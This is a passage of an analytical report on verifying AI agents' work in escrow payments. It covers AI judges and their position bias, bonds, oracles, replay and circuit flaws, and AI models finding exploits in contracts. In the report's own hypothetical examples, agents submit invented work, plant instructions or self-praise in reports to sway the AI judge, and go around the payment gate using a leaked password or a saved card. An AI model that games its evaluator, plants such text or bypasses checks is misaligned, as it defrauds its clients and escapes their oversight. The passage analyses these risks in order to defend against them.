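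*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. One of its benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts said which of two chatbot answers was better. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51.

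Chance probably explains only part of that gap. If two answers were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, and disagreements over ties may account for much of the remaining gap.

The judges differed far more on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88, and GPT-4o reached 0.31. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A client should therefore test a judge on examples of the kind of work it will evaluate before relying on a general ranking. Stronger models released since April may judge better.

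People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares AI judges' agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. On one benchmark, the best AI judge had a kappa of 0.75, against 0.92 for people. On another it had 0.62, against 0.56 for people, so a better model probably wouldn't agree with them much more. The paper also found that switching to a larger or newer model doesn't always make a judge more reliable, so a contract should name the exact version and a substitute in case the vendor withdraws it.

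Detailed criteria seem to greatly improve agreement between human and AI evaluators. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to cyberattacks, has three AI judges score specific checkpoints. A security expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94, and the scores differed by at most one point for 98% of the checkpoints. Only one expert took part, so other experts might agree less with the judges.

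The client could follow this example by asking whether the report names the five suppliers whose prices rose most, instead of whether it is insightful. Such criteria have the same weakness as software tests, because a report can meet them all and still give bad advice.

### Bias and text inside the work

Norman and colleagues also showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. A fair judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference. The two biased judges had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, so asking a judge the same question again may just repeat its bias. When two agents compete for one payment, the gate should query the judge in both orders and treat a changed verdict as undecided.

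Padding the report probably wouldn't help the provider, because the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

But the provider also chooses the words the judge reads. It could praise its own thoroughness in the report or include an instruction to the judge, as in the scan with the line of pale grey type. The length test doesn't cover either tactic, and high agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show that a judge can resist text written to influence it. A provider that knows the model and the prompt can also test drafts privately before submitting one. If each attempt costs a few cents and approval is worth 200 USDC, the provider can afford thousands of attempts.

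For the invoice table, ordinary code can remove everything except the agreed fields before the judge sees it, though a supplier's name could still contain a short instruction. The client can't filter a report this way because the prose has to stay. The client could commit to a secret prompt for the judge and reveal it after delivery, but then the provider couldn't test the judge before accepting the job. Sending a random share of approved reports to a human reviewer avoids this problem but costs more.

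### Circle's sample application and its plans for disputes

A sample application for Arc, a blockchain from Circle, the issuer of USDC, lets an AI model decide whether to release funds from escrow. A client and a freelancer agree on criteria, a deadline and an amount of USDC. The client deposits the USDC in a smart contract, the freelancer uploads the work, and an OpenAI vision model compares it with the criteria. The contract then pays the freelancer or refunds the client. Circle also publishes a code walk-through for this kind of application.

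The sample application runs the vision model outside the blockchain, and its developer also controls the wallets, so both sides need to trust the developer as well as the model. The sample shows other developers how to connect the parts, but it includes no evidence of how well the model judges work.

The escrow uses Circle's Refund Protocol, which has a named arbiter. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments*, the arbiter can refund the payer during a lock-up period. Afterwards, the recipient can withdraw the money without the arbiter unless a dispute is still open. Circle lists malicious arbiters among unsolved problems.

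The sample application's steps don't include an appeal. In October 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a project in which AI and human jurors or arbitrators would judge disputed work by agents. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that the plan also involves staking, in which participants make deposits they can lose. Allaire did not present the project as an available service.

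### Accepting a claim unless someone challenges it

Paying somebody to judge every job is wasteful if most work is acceptable. An *optimistic oracle* accepts a claim by default and brings in judges only after a challenge. A prominent example is UMA, a blockchain protocol that decides the outcomes of bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe the main steps:

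1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, which is a deposit they can lose.
2. Others can dispute the answer during a set challenge period, and have to stake money to do so.
3. If nobody does, the answer stands.
4. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's token decide.

The challenge period lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). A vote takes another 48 to 96 hours. Voters first commit to their choices and reveal them later, and those who vote for the losing answer lose part of their stake.

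Few claims reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposed answers to Polymarket questions and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. A first dispute can also reset the question without a vote, and somebody then proposes a new answer.

A low dispute rate is good evidence of correct answers only if people are checking. Anyone with money on a Polymarket question has a reason to check the proposed answer. In the invoice job, probably only the client has a reason to check. The agent's operator could post a bond with its table, then get the bond back along with the payment if the client didn't object within 48 hours. This is Masumi's rule with a bond added. Requiring a smaller bond from the client would discourage it from disputing good work just to delay payment.

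### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

In 2025, Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others disagreed because he had no tie or the pieces didn't match.

Users proposed and disputed both "Yes" and "No", so the question went to UMA's token holders, who voted "No". Traders who objected said that a few holders had too much control and that the decision was subjective. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation. Everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn, so settling the dispute required a definition of "suit" rather than better evidence from the summit.

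The complaint about control has some basis. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that UMA's five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes. The top 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. This doesn't show that anyone manipulated the suit vote. But holders who have also bet on the outcome may gain more from a wrong decision than they lose on their tokens.

The penalty for voting with the losing side also encourages voters to side with the likely majority, whatever the right answer is. If the answer is obvious, they can expect the majority to choose it, but if the question is ambiguous, they may follow the largest holders instead. Keeping votes secret until voting ends helps, but a large holder can still announce its choice in advance.

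Polymarket has since changed its process. Nechepurenko's records show a managed version of the oracle from August 2025, which can restrict who may propose an answer. The records don't establish that the suit dispute caused the change. Restricting proposers may prevent careless proposals, but token holders still have the final vote.

Market creators can also clarify a question after trading has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications. Of those matched to a particular request, 83% came after the request was created but before the first proposed answer. A clarification might have settled what counted as a suit. In an escrow contract, however, a client could use the same power to add requirements to a half-finished report, so any clarification should require the provider's consent.

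Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the vote. They gave five models 259 disputed questions, ran each three times and took the majority answer. The models matched UMA's result in 71% to 90% of cases. This measures agreement with UMA, so a model that disagreed with a wrong decision would be marked wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the decision, but the models may still have used later information.

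Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a question's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that unclear wording isn't decisive, and that most disputes come from events and conflicting reports. But the models may be bad at spotting unclear wording, and the suit question shows how much trouble one undefined word can cause.

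### How large the bond has to be

Let R be the payment, c the cost of honest work, p the probability that somebody detects worthless work, and B the provider's bond. Honest work earns R − c. A provider that does nothing and submits an invented table collects R if nobody notices and loses B if somebody does. Honest work pays at least as well if:

> R − c ≥ (1 − p)R − pB, or c ≤ p(R + B)

Suppose the invoice job pays 200 USDC, honest work costs 120, and the client detects a worthless table 30% of the time:

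> 120 ≤ 0.3 × (200 + B), so B ≥ 200

Without a bond, the client would have to detect at least 60% of worthless tables (120 / 200). A small bond lowers the required detection rate only slightly. In a proposal by hitesh.eth, a customer puts 100 units in escrow, a repair technician posts 20 as collateral, and an independent person reviews any dispute. If the repair costs the technician 60, the reviewer still needs to detect half of the sham repairs, because 60 / (100 + 20) = 0.5. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026), the proposal is still only a plan, and the next step is a trial on a test network.

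The formula assumes that honest work always passes. If the evaluator wrongly rejects it with probability q, the condition becomes:

> c ≤ (p − q)(R + B)

| Honest work rejected (q) | Smallest bond that deters cheating | Honest provider's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 USDC | 80 USDC |
| 5% | 280 USDC | 56 USDC |
| 10% | 400 USDC | 20 USDC |
| 15% | 600 USDC | −40 USDC |

In the last row, an honest provider would lose money on average and should refuse the job. A bigger bond can't make up for an evaluator that often rejects good work. Bonds also tie up money. An agent with 50 jobs in progress and a 200 USDC bond on each would need 10,000 USDC in deposits.

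### How many rows to check

The detection probability depends on how bad the table is. If the agent invented 8,000 of the 10,000 rows, a random sample of three would include at least one invented row 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Occasional errors are much harder to find. If 2% of the rows are wrong, a sample of 50 misses every error 36% of the time:

> 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If 2% of the rows contain errors, the client needs to check 228 rows, chosen at random after delivery, for a 99% chance of finding at least one error, because 0.98^228 ≈ 0.01. At 30 seconds per invoice, a person would need almost two hours, and the evaluator's fee of 2 USDC in the ERC-8183 example wouldn't cover that time.

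One wrong row isn't always a good reason to refuse payment. Suppose the parties would accept a table with 0.5% errors but not one with 2%. The sample of 228 rows would contain at least one error from the acceptable table 68% of the time. The client could instead check 1,000 rows and reject the table only if 11 or more are wrong. It would then reject a table with 0.5% errors about 1% of the time, and accept one with 2% errors about as often. The contract should state both the sample size and the threshold.

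### Collusion, careless reviewers and discarded identities

These figures assume that the evaluator does its job. In the ERC-8183 example it earns 2 USDC for an approval whether or not it opens the table. The client or the platform could occasionally send it a table with known errors, and take away a deposit if it approves one. If 5% of its tables are such traps, and a proper check costs 1.50 USDC, the evaluator needs a deposit of at least 28 USDC:

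> 1.50 ≤ 0.05 × (2 + 28)

Traps don't prevent bribery, because the provider can tell the evaluator which table is real. The provider saves 120 USDC by skipping the work and could offer the evaluator nearly all of it. If an audit would expose the evaluator 5% of the time, the evaluator would need almost 2,400 USDC at stake to make the bribe unprofitable, which is hard to justify for a fee of 2 USDC.

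Collusion can also hurt an honest provider. If the client receives the forfeited bond, getting the evaluator to reject good work earns it 200 USDC plus its refund, and it can keep the table. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an independent AI overseer decide whether the agent was malicious or negligent, with the bond going either to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The pool is safer when the client has any influence over the judge.

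Another difficulty is that outsiders who challenge false claims must find enough of them to cover the cost of checking. If checking a table costs 2 USDC and a successful challenge earns 100, checking covers its cost only if at least one table in 50 is bad. When cheating becomes rarer than that, outsiders have no reason to check, and cheating becomes profitable again. A steady fee for random checks avoids this, but somebody has to pay it even when all the work is good.

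A ban has little effect on an agent that can return under a new blockchain address. The gate can take the bond, but later clients won't connect the new address with the old record. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent's cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent enters the market. Clients could then hold the owner responsible, but operators would lose their anonymity.

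### Reputation as a form of bond

A good record can also discourage cheating because an operator that changes identity loses it. The honest provider in the first row of the bond table earns 80 USDC per job. If starting again meant losing three jobs, its record would be worth 240 USDC, more than the 200 USDC bond it would otherwise need.

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, is meant to make such records portable between marketplaces. It defines public registries for agents' identities, client feedback, and the results of independent checks. A client could look up an agent's history before choosing it, or ask for a smaller bond from an agent with a long record.

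An operator can still plant dishonest feedback in a public registry by hiring its own agent from a second address, losing only the fees. At a platform fee of 2%, and ignoring network charges, one fake job for 200 USDC costs the operator 4 USDC, while fifty fake jobs for 1 USDC each cost 1 USDC in total. A client should therefore give more weight to feedback from reviewers it already trusts, and to larger jobs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching payment records for circular transactions, which would expose the simplest versions of this scheme.

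An operator with a genuine record may still be tempted to cheat once. A history worth 240 USDC won't protect a client who offers 10,000 USDC for a single job, so the bond should grow with the payment. A record in one kind of work is also weak evidence of skill in another. hitesh.eth's proposal would tie reputation to a particular community or type of work, so 500 good invoice tables wouldn't count as evidence that an agent can write a useful spending report. The operator can also switch to a cheaper model while keeping the same identity, and the old feedback would then apply to an agent that no longer does the work.

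## Faults in the verifier, the contract and its timing

Bonds and reputation can discourage a provider from cheating, but they don't fix a bug in the gate. Even if the parties in the invoice job choose the right claim, a faulty gate can pay for it twice, accept a proof of something false, or withhold payment from a provider who did the work.

### How one proof could collect two payments

Suppose the client orders a second table in November, for 10,000 new invoices, again at 200 USDC. Both contracts pay when an evaluator signs the statement "this provider's table matches the scans". For the second order, the provider submits the signed statement from October. The signature is still valid, so a gate that checks only the signature pays again, and the client has spent 400 USDC on one table.

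Reusing an old proof like this is a *replay*. The remedy is *binding*, which ties a proof to one particular payment. The evaluator signs a digest of all the details:

> d = H(blockchain ‖ gate ‖ job number ‖ provider's address ‖ scans' digest ‖ table's digest ‖ amount)

The gate computes d from its own records and the submitted table's digest, then checks the signature against d. The November job has a different number and different scans, so October's signature fails the check. A zero-knowledge proof gets the same protection if d is part of its public instance.

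| Detail in the proof | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Blockchain and gate | A copy of the contract on another blockchain pays for the same work |
| Job number | October's proof collects November's payment |
| Recipient | A stranger copies the proof while it waits in the blockchain's queue, and claims the money |
| Input | The provider transcribes an easier set of invoices |
| Amount | A proof for a 20 USDC instalment releases all 200 USDC |

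The same proof could still arrive twice for the same job, so the gate also has to record that it has paid. It should record the job number rather than a hash of the proof, because with some proof systems an observer can turn a valid proof into another that also passes but has a different hash. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws, explains this problem. Systems that hide who is paying can't record a job number openly. They use a *nullifier*, a one-time value tied to each deposit, and the contract refuses any withdrawal whose nullifier has already been used.

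ZkInferenceEscrow's one-time number binds the client's payment in this way, and one of ERC-8183's examples does the same for bids. According to the copy on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, each bidder signs the blockchain's identifier, the hook's address, the job number and the price, so nobody can present the bid as an offer for another job.

Omitting one check from a verifier can cause large financial losses. The Coreum bridge moved the cryptocurrency XRP between two blockchains. Its operators' software looked for payments with a Coreum recipient in the memo but didn't check that the payments had gone to the bridge. Protos' *Coreum bridge loses 99.7% of XRP reserve in $200K exploit* reports that the bridge paid out 199,916 XRP in August 2026 against deposits it had never received. A majority of the operators had signed every withdrawal, but they all ran the same faulty code.

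An identifier can also be incomplete. Zellic's *Missing fields in calculation of verifying key hash* describes a hash that left out five fields of a verifying key. Two keys that differed only in those fields had the same hash, so a gate that relied on it couldn't distinguish them.

### Facts that change after the check

Suppose the agent also pays the invoices, and the gate requires proof that each one is still unpaid. The client's staff meanwhile pay 1% of the open invoices by hand every day. If an hour passes between the check and the payment, about 4 of the 10,000 payments will be duplicates (10,000 × 0.01 / 24). After a week, it's about 680:

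> 10,000 × (1 − 0.99^7) ≈ 680

The proofs were true when the agent obtained them, but the gate has to make sure that each proven fact is *fresh*, meaning it still holds when the action runs.

The simplest remedy is an expiry time, counted from the check and not from when the proof arrived. A ten-minute limit would cut the expected duplicates to fewer than one. But the limit has to leave time to produce the proof. Solberg's prover needed 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token request, so a one-minute limit would reject all such proofs.

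The gate is safer if it looks up the invoice again as part of making the payment, or reserves the invoice so that nobody else can pay it. A reservation needs an expiry time in case the agent crashes while holding it. If the gate can't control the fact, the proof can cover changes that might happen in the meantime, as the Airlock's delayed obligation does.

For the same reason, a gate shouldn't hand over a document in return for a blockchain deposit until several more blocks have followed it.

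### Circuits with a missing equation

A zero-knowledge verifier checks equations, and it can enforce a rule only if somebody wrote an equation for it. Suppose a circuit must show that an invoice total x isn't zero. The usual method is for the prover to supply a helper value h, and for the circuit to require:

> x × h = 1

If x is 4, h = 1/4 works, but if x is 0, no value of h works. (Circuits use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, but every number except zero still has a suitable h.) A programmer might write the code that calculates h but forget to include the equation. Tests with honest data would still pass, because the program calculates h correctly, but the verifier would also accept a total of zero.

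Such a circuit is *under-constrained*. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws in systems that use SNARKs, a family of short proofs that are quick to check. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those left the circuit under-constrained. The most common cause was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations. Most of the flaws came from audit reports, so the survey may miss kinds that auditors rarely find.

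The most serious recent case was in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the details of payments. The project's disclosure, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, describes a circuit whose check could accept false inputs to one multiplication. The flaw was present from May 2022 until June 2026 and would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. Several audits had missed it (BlockSec, 2026).

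Nobody has confirmed that anyone exploited the flaw. Zcash's founder thinks it's unlikely, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*, but hidden payments make it hard to be sure. The coin still lost about half its value after the disclosure. A private escrow gate would have the same weakness, because the secrecy that protects the invoices would also hide a forged payment.

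### Random numbers and verifying keys

In protocols such as sumcheck, the prover can get the random numbers by hashing its own messages, a step called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. The hash has to cover every value the prover might want to change. If it leaves one out, the prover can see the "random" number before choosing that value, and the check no longer reliably catches false proofs.

Chaliasos and colleagues attribute one well-known group of these errors, "Frozen Heart", to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems. Developers who followed the papers faithfully could still write an unsound verifier. In June 2025, a related mistake was found in a program for confidential transfers on the Solana blockchain, and developers disabled the affected parts.

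Verifiers can also rely too much on what the prover sends. OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* reports flaws in six systems for proving that a program ran correctly, all of which let false claims pass. OtterSec writes that such bugs usually come from values that the prover supplies and the verifier uses in its equations. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* describes a verifier that used four numbers from the proof without comparing them with the trusted verifying key. The fix is to recompute each such value or check it against something the prover can't change.

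A proof system may be safe in one gate and unsafe in another. A flaw in SP1, a widely used system, affected only gates that passed certain kinds of proof directly to one version of its verifier, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026).

The first known attacks on working proof circuits exploited a much simpler mistake. Two projects had skipped the last step of the setup procedure that some systems need to put random values into the verifying key. Two values that should have been independent kept the same placeholder, so the verifier accepted forged proofs. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes both cases. An attacker took 2.9 ETH, about $5,000, from Veil, a payment service. The money was later returned in full, according to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*. Well-meaning hackers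 took about $1.4 million from Foom, a lottery, emptying it to keep the money from being stolen.

zkSecurity admits that its own audits might have missed this, since they often exclude the deployment. For a gate, the audit should therefore cover the verifier that's actually running. ZkInferenceEscrow's outdated verifier was another error that nobody could have found in the circuit's code alone.

Confirmed losses are still small compared with what these flaws could have allowed. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no public attack in 2024, and zkSecurity knew of none before Veil and Foom in February 2026. The largest malicious loss among the cases here came in November 2026, when zkLink Nova's bridge lost between $779,000 and $786,000 in a single transaction. Checking the mathematics of a proof wouldn't have been enough to prevent it. Fernandez (2026), in *zkLink Nova, una prueba forjada vacía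 su puente en Ethereum*, reports that the cryptography was not broken and the fault was in how the system accounted for its state.

### Faults in the contract around the verifier

A contract can pay twice for one good proof if it records the payment too late. Suppose it pays the provider, calls an outside program such as a hook, and only then marks the job as paid. The outside program can call the contract again before the job is marked as paid (a *re-entrant call*) and trigger a second payment. One contract usually holds many clients' money, so the second 200 USDC would come out of another client's escrow. The contract should mark the job as paid before it makes any outside call, and refuse new calls until the current one has finished.

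Another danger is an ERC-8183 hook that blocks every step except the refund. Checking the hook beforehand may not protect the provider, because the client could replace its code after work starts. The standard advises against hooks that can change after a job begins but doesn't forbid them, so the provider should also check whether the hook can be changed.

It is harder to decide whether anyone should be able to replace the gate's own code. If nobody can, a flaw in the verifier is permanent. Repairing a circuit normally changes its verifying key, so the gate needs a new verifier too. ZKsync, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to settle large numbers of transactions on Ethereum, had to replace its verifier after developers found an input missing from a circuit, according to its *Incident Report*. Scroll, a similar system, replaced its verifier to get security fixes, according to its *Announcement*.

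But whoever can install a better verifier can also install one that accepts everything. Projects usually divide this power among several key holders. L2BEAT, a site that monitors such systems, records that Scroll replaced an independent council with a group from its own team in June 2026. Changes now need approval from 3 of the group's 4 members, rather than 9 of the council's 12, so a thief needs only three keys.

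A compulsory delay before any change would give clients and providers time to object or leave, but it would also leave known flaws open in the meantime. Emergency powers avoid the delay. The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) describes a board that can approve urgent changes without the usual vote by token holders. An escrow gate would be safer if an emergency group could only stop payments for a limited time, and new code still had to go through the full delay. Someone who stole the group's keys could then hold up the 200 USDC but couldn't take it.

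### AI agents that look for flaws

Anthropic published a benchmark in December 2025 with 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited. Ten AI models between them exploited 207, or 51%. On EVMbench, a 2026 benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, the best model at launch exploited just over 70% of the flaws in the attack test. In the benchmark's separate detection test, the best model found fewer than half. Both benchmarks use known flaws, some of which the models may have seen in training, and newer models have appeared since.

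AI has also found flaws that people had missed. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the Zcash flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 a day after the model's release. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. People still had to confirm the flaw and work out which projects it affected.

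This changes Szabo's test, under which a vending machine is safe as long as its till holds less than a break-in would cost. If AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws, a gate that safely guarded a million dollars last year may not be safe now, even though its code hasn't changed. The owner can run the same models before an attacker does, and should repeat the search whenever a better model comes out.

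### Actions that go around the gate

All of these repairs are useless if the agent can get what it wants by another route. The system must therefore check every access to every protected object, a requirement that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named *complete mediation* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They were also wary of relying on remembered results of earlier checks, since permissions can change in the meantime.

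In the invoice job, the client might put a gate in front of the payment tool but leave the accounting password in a file the agent can read. The agent could then log in and pay anyone, and the gate's records would show no violation. The TanStack attackers used a similar gap when they reached the publishing credential before the tests had finished. The client should list every password, tool and network connection that gives access to the money, and close or gate each one.

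Ciliberto and colleagues' theorems about proof-carrying contracts assume that the agent is isolated, meaning that the contract's tools are its only channel to the world. Their compliance proof covers only control steps and calls with an accepted proof, so it does not cover actions taken by another route.

Suppose the travel agency's agent has committed 1,900 of the family's 2,000 EUR, and can also log in to a hotel's website and pay with the family's saved card. It books a 300 EUR room there without any proof, bringing the total to 2,200 EUR.

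Adding the website to the models wouldn't solve this, because the agent could then never prove that a call stays within the budget, just as it can't when a booking charge has no upper limit. The only solution is to remove the card or put it behind the Airlock too.

The Airlock also has to be the program that both sides think it is. The parties check this by remote attestation, so Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host it. Given the attacks on trusted hardware, the parties would be wiser to consider who the host is.

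### When the gate refuses finished work

A sound verifier can still reject good proofs if it lacks *completeness*, which means that an honest prover can always get a true claim accepted. Of the 141 flaws in the SNARK survey, 14 broke completeness and 124 broke soundness. The survey covers security flaws, so its counts don't measure how often ordinary failures stop a good proof.

These failures happen in working systems. In August 2025, a completeness bug stopped Scroll from producing proofs, which delayed users' withdrawals. No money was at risk, according to the Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08*. OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Audit* describes a worse fault in another system. Under certain settings, that system would have permanently stopped accepting results, with the provers' bonds locked inside.

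If a verifier breaks shortly before an escrow's deadline, the provider can lose as much as it would if an ERC-8183 evaluator never responded.

Many remedies for wrongful payment make wrongful refusal more likely. One is to require several independently written verifiers to agree. Suppose each one fails to accept a good proof 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | A false claim gets through if | Good proofs refused |
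|---|---|---|
| One verifier | That verifier wrongly accepts it | 1% |
| Both of two | Both wrongly accept it | 1.99% |
| Two of three | At least two wrongly accept it | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three verifiers to agree is better than using a single verifier on both counts, as long as the verifiers, unlike Coreum's operators, don't share code. If they use different proof systems, the provider also has to pay for a separate proof for each.

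Restricting who may submit proofs costs less. Scroll says a serious flaw in April 2025 couldn't be meaningfully exploited because outsiders weren't allowed to run its provers. But an approved prover could still have exploited the flaw, and if the approved provers stop working, nobody gets paid.

Stopping the gate while developers repair it prevents further losses but also delays honest users. Zcash froze the affected part of its system for about 24 hours, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability*. The developers did this partly because publishing the repair first would have shown attackers where the flaw was.

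An escrow contract can share that cost more fairly by pausing its deadlines during a freeze. If the gate closes for 24 hours, every open job gets another 24 hours before the client can claim a refund. The client's money stays locked an extra day, but the provider doesn't lose 200 USDC because of somebody else's bug. Both sides also need a limit on how long a freeze can last and a rule for who gets the money if the gate never reopens.

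## When a valid proof certifies the wrong thing

Suppose the gate has none of those faults. The verifier accepts only true claims, the contract runs exactly as written, and nobody can bypass the gate. The client in the invoice job can still pay 200 USDC for a useless table, because the claim it agreed to may be true even if the table is useless.

### Fidelity and adequacy

The compliance theorem for the travel contract covers only what the Airlock's records contain. Ciliberto and colleagues add two conditions under which it also protects the family's actual money and trip. Let w be the state of the world, including the real charges and reservations, and s the recorded state. The relation ρ(w, s) means s describes w correctly.

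*Fidelity* means that a correct record stays correct:

> if ρ(w, s) holds, and an operation covered by its model can lead from (w, s) to (w′, s′), then ρ(w′, s′) holds

The record must also be correct when the contract starts. *Adequacy* means that the contract's requirements, applied to a correct record, guarantee what the parties want:

> if ρ(w, s) and C(s) hold, then Safe(w) holds
>
> if ρ(w, s) and Goal(s) hold, then Goal_W(w) holds

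C(s) and Goal(s) are the contract's clauses and payment condition, as before. Safe(w) is the protection the family wants, such as total charges of at most 2,000 EUR, and Goal_W(w) is the outcome it is paying for. If both conditions and the earlier assumptions hold, the family is protected at every instant, and payment starts only when the outcome actually holds.

Ciliberto and colleagues trace this argument to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave and Jackson separate what people want from a machine (the requirement R), what the machine itself must do (the specification S) and facts about its surroundings (the domain knowledge K). The machine is useful if:

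> K and S together imply R

In the travel contract, R could be that the family has a room every night, and S that the gate pays only when it has three hotel confirmations. K then has to include the assumption that hotels honour their confirmations. If they don't, the gate can meet its specification and the family can still be left without a room.

### A cancelled booking and a missing fee

A hotel can break fidelity by cancelling a confirmed booking. If it cancels night 2 without notifying the Airlock, the record still shows night 2 as booked, and the agent can use that false record to prove the goal and collect the 300 EUR.

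The parties could instead define the entry as "the hotel confirmed night 2 on 3 May", which stays true after a cancellation. But three such entries no longer imply that three rooms are booked, so adequacy fails instead.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording an expiry time with each confirmation. The hotel promises to hold the room until then, and the contract pays only if the confirmation hasn't expired. This works if the hotel keeps its promise, which its signature on the confirmation can't guarantee. The expiry check also protects the family only when payment starts, so the expiry time should be late enough to cover the stay.

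Adequacy can fail even when every record is correct. Suppose the budget clause had counted only room prices, and the family booked nights at 900, 500 and 500 EUR. The recorded total of 1,900 EUR would satisfy the clause, but if the hotels added 8% in fees, the family would pay 2,052 EUR.

The remedy is to record the most that each payment could cost. Before asking a payment provider for, say, a single-use virtual card, the Airlock writes the card's limit in a ledger. For each payment, the following must hold:

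> amount charged ≤ limit on the card ≤ limit in the ledger

If the limits in the ledger add up to at most 2,000 EUR, the charges do too. With fees included, the three nights need limits of 972, 540 and 540 EUR. The first two total 1,512 EUR, so the Airlock would refuse the third. This proof relies on the provider enforcing its limits. If the provider lets charges slightly exceed them, the ledger has to include that margin.

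No calculation can show that Safe(w) is what the family really wants. Someone has to read it and decide.

### What each invoice claim lets through

The invoice job has the same gap, and the client can choose how much the proof must show. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and the figures are invented.

| Claim | A table that still passes | How to exclude it, and the cost |
|---|---|---|
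| The client received a file | An empty file | A program counts the rows and columns, for less than a cent |
| It has 10,000 rows and the right columns | Invented suppliers and amounts | The client supplies the true total from its accounts, if it has one |
| The amounts add up to that total | Invented amounts adjusted to give the right sum | A person compares 228 random rows with the scans, in almost two hours |
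| The sampled rows match the scans | Correct except for a few very large invoices | The person also checks the 100 largest, in another 50 minutes |
| Every row matches its scan | A perfect copy of duplicate or fraudulent invoices | The client compares the invoices with its orders and deliveries, which takes records the agent may not have |

The check on the total depends on whether the agent knows the total in advance. If it does, it can invent 9,999 amounts and choose the last one to make the sum come out right. The client can prevent this by committing to the total and revealing it after delivery. But if an honest agent misreads one amount in 1,000, it will make about ten mistakes, and the chance that it makes none is only 0.005%:

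> 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

Requiring an exact match would therefore reject nearly every honest table. Suppose the client instead accepts any total within 2%. An agent could then read only 2,000 invoices and enter their average amount for each of the other 8,000. If the standard deviation of the amounts is about equal to their average, the estimated total would typically be off by about 2%, so this table would pass roughly two times out of three.

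A random sample has a different weakness because it treats all rows alike. If the only errors are in the five largest invoices, a sample of 228 rows misses all five 89% of the time:

> (1 − 228/10,000)^5 ≈ 0.89

Those five errors could cost more than hundreds of small ones, which is why the client should always check the largest invoices.

Checking every row by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 83 hours. The client is unlikely to pay for that on a 200 USDC job, and the check would confirm only that the table matches the scans. If a supplier sent the same invoice twice, an accurate table will list it twice, and the client may pay it twice.

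Other kinds of proof leave similar gaps. A provider can honestly prove that it ran a hollow model, a patch can pass its tests without fixing the bug, and an evaluator can sign a mistaken verdict.

### Why paying for a proof can make the gap wider

A useless table that passes the check would mostly be an accident if no payment were involved, but once payment depends on passing, the provider has a reason to look for such tables. There are three older arguments about when this matters.

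In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides effort between work the employer can measure and work it can't. In a simple version, the worker's cost depends only on total effort:

> worker's gain = fixed payment + bonus × measured effort − cost of total effort

A worker who moves an hour from unmeasured to measured work earns a larger bonus for no extra effort, so even a small bonus can draw all effort away from the unmeasured work. If the result is worthless without that work, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage. A well-known example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

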